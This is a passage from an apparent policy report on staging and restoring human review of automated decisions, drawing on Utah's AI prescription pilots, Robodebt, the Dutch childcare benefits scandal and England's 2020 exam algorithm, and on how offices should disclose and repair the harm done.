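If monitoring shows that reviewers add little, an office can reduce their role in stages. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Nolla Health runs an app that asks adults with mild or moderate acne for photographs and a medical history, then chooses from a fixed set of skin treatments. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages in the pilot, which ends on 5 October 2027.

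| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone later | Checks a sample each week |

Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100, which hardly affects what the pilot can establish.

The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This agreement rate has the same weakness as the one for VioGén, since clinicians who saw the recommendation first may have gone along with it. The rate also doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements were over matters of taste or dangerous mistakes.

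The contract behind the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds the company to its safety protocol, which the parties can change only in writing. It allows vetted outside auditors to check de-identified data. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and specifies that Utah does not endorse the product. The liability term matters most once physicians review fewer cases. The company has a clear financial reason to stop paying a physician to read every case, since prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

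An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is better than using a single total, because an AI could handle blood pressure tablets well and another class of drug badly.

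In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending that pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, including for side effects and new drug interactions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, by contrast, describes routine renewals as administrative work that clinicians could safely delegate to an AI. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

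Public Citizen is right about the design, but whether the design is a fault depends on what continuous review would catch. The board's objection is harder to answer with a clean record, because a physician who checks only what the AI recorded can't see a side effect that the AI never asked about. A pilot therefore also has to follow up with patients.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases establish

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ n.

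| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. One serious error among the 500 would raise the limit to just under 1%.

The calculation assumes that the physician notices every serious error. If she caught only 60% of seeded errors, a clean record in 500 cases would still be consistent with a serious error rate of up to about 1%. An office should therefore test its reviewers before relying on them to declare the system safe.

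Even with a perfect physician, the inference can break in several ways:

- **Rare harms.** If one user in 5,000 has a skin cancer that the AI mistakes for acne, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 500 patients does.
- **Different patients.** If only 40 of the 500 have dark skin, a clean record leaves an error rate of up to 7% for them. People who sign up early may also differ from those who come later.
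- **A changed model.** The 500 cases describe the version that handled them. After an update, the count for the new version starts at zero.

Many errors can also occur at once. If a phone maker changes how its camera corrects colour, the AI could misjudge hundreds of photographs in the same week, and reviewers would have seen no sign of the problem in earlier cases.

### When to restore review

The office should decide what would bring reviewers back before it reduces their role, when nobody yet has a failure to explain away. For the benefits office, the conditions might be these:

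| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious error, such as refusing a terminally ill claimant | A caseworker reads every similar claim until the office knows the cause |
| Nine or more errors in a random sample of 200, when the office accepts a 2% error rate | Full review returns for that type of claim |
| A new version of the model, or a redesigned hospital form | Engineers rerun old claims, then the office repeats the first stage |
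| A new group of claimants, such as people with a newly covered illness | Full review for that group |

The threshold of nine allows for chance variation. At a true error rate of 2%, a sample of 200 contains four errors on average, and nine or more only about 2% of the time. The manager who saves money by cutting review shouldn't decide whether an event meets a condition.

The sample size determines how long a fault can last. Suppose a fault affects 1% of decisions and the office checks 20 a week. The office has an 18% chance of finding an example in any one week and needs nearly 12 weeks to have a 90% chance, and the people affected in the meantime will already have received their letters.

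Restoring review also requires reviewers. Reading all 10,000 claims takes about three full-time staff, and an office that has moved them elsewhere can't get them back in a day. It needs either trained staff it can recall or a plan to pause automated decisions while claimants continue to receive money.

### Removing a reviewer too early or too late

People who argue for keeping a reviewer until the evidence for removing her is overwhelming assume that she does no harm in the meantime. Suppose caseworkers make 12 correct and 20 harmful overrides per 1,000 claims. Over the office's 10,000 claims a year, they would spend 5,000 hours on review and add a net 80 errors.

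Without the caseworkers, a new fault in the model would lead to more wrong decisions before it was found. Suppose that a fault makes the model wrong on an extra 2% of claims, and that sampling takes three months to reveal it. The office makes 50 more wrong decisions in that time, and caseworkers who catch 60% of errors would have stopped 30 of them. If all errors are equally harmful, the office still does better without the caseworkers, even in a year with such a fault.

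But suppose the 30 are wrongful refusals, the 80 are wrongful grants, and a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm. Weighted by harm, the comparison is then 120 against 80, and keeping the caseworkers is worthwhile if such a fault occurs in more than two years out of three. An office that expects such a fault once every ten years should remove the caseworkers or, better, first find out why they override so badly and fix that.

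Offices are likely to err towards keeping reviewers, because an official who removes them may have to answer publicly for the 30 refusals, while hardly anyone will ask about the 80 grants. Withdrawing review at random would give the office better evidence. For six months, it could let software issue a random half of the clear grants without review, have caseworkers read the other half, and investigate a sample from each. In the EU and Britain, it would first need a legal basis for automating those decisions.

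Mild acne treatment is a sensible place to try removing the reviewer. Patients choose the service, the AI can select only from approved treatments, and some users might otherwise see no doctor. Refusing a disability claim has none of these features, so success in Utah would be weak evidence for letting software refuse claims without human review.

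## Responding when an automated system has caused harm

Even with careful monitoring, an office will sometimes discover that a system has been harming people for months. It then has to decide how quickly to stop the system, whom to tell and what it owes the people harmed. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and England have faced these decisions in public, over systems much simpler than today's AI.

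### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A person's entitlement depended on what she earned each fortnight. The tax office had only employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the system divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered.

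Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives A$500 in benefits for each. The system averages her earnings over the year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If that income would have cancelled her benefit, the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. Although she owes nothing, a 10% penalty brings her bill to A$7,150.

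Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, and a mismatch started an investigation. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff did this about 20,000 times a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches, mostly without staff. Recipients had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them.

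Officials had early warnings. In 2014 the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers also warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal sent to ministers for approval in 2015 didn't mention averaging.

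Two outside checks also failed. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave a false account of the legal advice, and ministers then used the Ombudsman's favourable report to defend the scheme. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. Appeals therefore helped only some of the people who brought them, and few outsiders noticed the pattern because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

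In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared four other people. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to investigators can't be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

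The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019. The following year it announced refunds of A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts, with write-offs totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants (The New Daily, 2026), an average of about A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says people who choose an individual assessment should expect payments to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

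### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch system included human review. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a model to score new and changed childcare benefit claims for the risk of mistakes. The model had learned from past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Each month, officials examined the highest-scoring claims before the office paid them.

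Those officials saw neither the score nor the reason the model had picked a claim, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament. Hiding a score can protect a reviewer from anchoring, but it also prevented officials from noticing that the model was selecting families for a bad reason.

Being selected for a check could itself harm a family. While officials checked a new claim, the family could wait months for its first payment. If parents didn't send the documents officials asked for, or the office failed to record them properly, the office wrongly reduced the benefit. Because the law was strict and officials applied it strictly, small mistakes then led to large repayment demands. A more accurate model would have sent fewer blameless families to officials, but it would not have changed what happened to a family that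 had made a small mistake.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that not being a Dutch citizen raised a childcare benefit claimant's risk score. This is documented from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the practice had begun in 2013. A second nationality did not affect a Dutch citizen's score. The regulator judged it discriminatory to use nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

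The 1,000 highest-scoring claims over-represented non-Dutch citizens, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry said this was partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

A deputy ombudsman had questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks, and it corrected that statement only in April 2019. By then, an employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules, so the regulator couldn't establish how often staff had run them. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

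Compensation has been slow and has sometimes gone to the wrong people. The government's latest progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), says officials had finished nearly all full assessments before the start of 2026, but many parents are still waiting for further damages. One foundation settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that each received at least €30,000, or at least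 €600 million in total, and that the mistake delayed help for real victims.

Children were also harmed. The government had promised to re-examine every case in which a child was taken from an affected family, but the re-examination is not going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti told parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026) that a court in The Hague had held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, in a judgment published on 25 November 2026.

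### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic forced the cancellation of school exams in 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's formula gave little weight to the predictions. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's recent results and its pupils' earlier attainment, then assigned the grades in order of rank.

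Suppose a teacher predicts five As, eight Bs, five Cs and two Ds for a class of 20, but the formula allows two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The pupils ranked third to fifth drop from A to B, those ranked ninth to thirteenth drop from B to C, and those ranked seventeenth and eighteenth drop from C to D. Half the class loses a grade, and the pupil in third place can't get an A however good her work is. Her teacher, who predicted the grades, has no power to correct the result.

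The formula lowered about 40% of teachers' predicted grades for A-levels, which many universities use for admission. The EDPS says this disproportionately affected disadvantaged students. Students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers predicted, which helped schools with more of these classes. Ofqual had a reason to adjust grades, because teachers' predictions were generous overall and some teachers were more generous than others.

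Parliament's education committee had asked Ofqual in July to publish the model so that others could examine it, but Ofqual did not publish the full details until results day, 13 August. An external advisory group had no power to change the model. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual wanted the society's experts to sign non-disclosure agreements.

After protests, Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. This restored most lost grades within days, although some university courses had already filled. It also raised the share of top A-level grades from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, which made the results harder to compare with other years'.

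### Why repair took four days or many years

| | Early warning | System stopped | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2014, legal advice and a test of averaging | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, damages continuing into 2028 |
| Dutch risk model | 2013, a deputy ombudsman's questions | November 2019 | Offers of further damages due by the end of 2027 |
| English grades | July 2020, a parliamentary committee | August 2020 | New grades within days |

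England could act quickly partly because Ofqual knew every pupil affected and already had another grade for each. In Australia and the Netherlands, years of delay had added debts, evictions and other losses that officials could not reverse by changing a record.

Robodebt used arithmetic and fixed rules, and Ofqual used a statistical formula. The Dutch model learned from examples but produced a fairly simple scorecard. The same failures could occur with a more capable AI system if nobody checks its legal basis, or if people must disprove a result they can't understand. But finding the victims could be harder. Anyone with the records can recalculate an average years later, but an office can't rerun a model it has replaced, or reconstruct what an AI agent did, unless it has saved the model version, the inputs and the log.

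### What disclosure does to trust after harm

Before-and-after surveys can't show how disclosure affected trust in these cases. Australia stopped averaging incomes a few months before the pandemic, during which the same agency began paying much larger benefits. In the Netherlands, confidence in politics rose early in the pandemic and fell later, while the scandal and the lockdowns overlapped. Ofqual withdrew its grades so quickly that an annual survey couldn't separate the reaction to the grades from the reaction to their withdrawal.

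Even with frequent surveys of the same people, it would be hard to tell why trust changed, because the public usually learns about the harm and the cover-up together. If trust falls the next day, the disclosure appears to be the cause, although people may be reacting to what it revealed.

In 2006 Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow reported an experiment that separated the effect of deception on trust from the effect of bad behaviour. People played a game in which they repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. Trust recovered when the partner behaved badly and then behaved well for several rounds, but when the same bad behaviour came with deception, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a promise to change.

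In a 2004 study by Peter Kim and colleagues, apologies repaired trust better than denials when the accusation concerned competence, but denials worked better when it concerned integrity. This helps explain why officials accused of knowingly breaking the law might deny it. But an apology worked better when later evidence showed that the accused person was guilty. An office whose files record early warnings should expect such evidence to emerge.

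Both experiments involved individuals in artificial situations, so the size of the effects may be very different when a government agency is dealing with someone who has lost her home. Their results agree with those of the experiments on advance disclosure, in which trust fell more when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

The argument that disclosure lowers trust is therefore right if the alternative is that nobody ever finds out. Suppose people rate an office as follows:

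| What people learn | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the fault stays hidden | 5.0 |
| The fault, from the office | 4.2 |
| The fault and the cover-up, from a journalist | 3.0 |

News of the fault lowers trust from 5.0 to 4.2, and news of a cover-up lowers it further, to 3.0. If the chance of exposure is q, hiding the fault gives average trust of 5.0 − 2q, which is below 4.2 when q is greater than 40%. These ratings are invented, but a fault that affects thousands of people is hard to hide, because some of them will appeal or see a lawyer. If the office did keep it secret, its higher rating would depend on wrongly refused claimants not knowing that it owed them money.

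### Whether disclosure invites lawsuits

An office's lawyers may advise it to admit nothing, because people can learn from an admission that they have a claim, and can use the admission as evidence. Robodebt partly supports this advice, since disclosure led to a larger bill. According to SBS, the 2021 settlement did not take account of information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original A$112 million.

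But silence would have saved money only if the scheme's flaws had never come to light, and much of that bill came from continuing the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that abandoning or drastically revising it then would have avoided much of the hardship and expense.

Hospitals provide better evidence on lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits, which some had feared would increase, fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline.

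An apology may work less well without compensation. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that US laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence did not reduce malpractice risk, and increased lawsuits against doctors who don't perform surgery. An apology might alert a patient to an error without giving her a reason not to sue. When an office admits a fault, it should therefore also announce how it will compensate people. It doesn't have to agree on the value of each person's loss before admitting what happened.

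### A procedure for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office discovers in September that its model has been misreading one hospital's redesigned form since March. The office has decided 600 claims that used the form and refused 240 of them. Fifteen people have appealed.

| Step | What the office does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or limit the system | Suspends refusals that rely on the form, and any recovery of money based on them | The same day |
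| Find everyone affected | Searches all claims that used the form, and saves the model, its inputs and its logs | One week |
| Restore human decisions | Has different caseworkers decide the 240 refused claims again without seeing the model's score | Four weeks |
| Publish the fault and its scale | Announces the cause, the dates, the number of claims and what it doesn't yet know, and writes to each person | One week, then monthly updates |
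| Compensate | Pays arrears and interest without requiring an application, then assesses other losses | Arrears with the new decision, other losses within six months |
| Report what changed | Publishes the results of the repair and a new test of the model | After three months and after a year |

Someone on duty at the benefits office must have the power to suspend part of the model without waiting for a committee. Suspending only part of it avoids delaying grants to people the fault doesn't affect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally not recover a debt while someone disputes it. The benefits office should go further and suspend recovery for everyone the fault may affect, since many of them won't know they have anything to dispute.

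Rereading 240 files takes 120 hours, or 18 working days for one caseworker. Suppose she finds 90 wrong refusals, 12 of which were appealed. If the office had corrected only the appealed refusals, as the Robodebt department did, it would have left 78 people without their money. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. In the benefits office, two successful appeals over the same form should be enough to start a search.

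In the public notice, the office should correct any earlier false statement, say when it first had reason to suspect a problem, and identify who was responsible for testing the model after the form changed. If it names only the caseworkers who accepted the model's recommendations, they become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a fault they did not create.

Compensation can be fast or accurate, but usually not both. If the office immediately pays £500 for distress to all 240 people, it spends £120,000, of which £75,000 goes to the 150 people it refused correctly. Waiting four weeks for the new decisions reduces the cost to £45,000, so the office should wait, while making urgent payments to anyone who can't afford food or rent. If the review were going to take two years, paying everyone a modest sum at once would be better. The Dutch payments were €30,000 each, so recognising someone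 as a victim by mistake was very expensive. Losses that vary a lot between people, such as those from an eviction, need individual assessment, but this shouldn't delay paying the arrears.

After promising reform, an agency still has to repair what went wrong. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, fully or in principle, but Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better while doing little about the deeper structural causes of such failures. The benefits office should report results that others can check, such as how many of the 90 people it has paid and whether the model now reads the new form correctly. If 11 of the 90 have moved and the office can't reach them, it should publish that number and keep looking.
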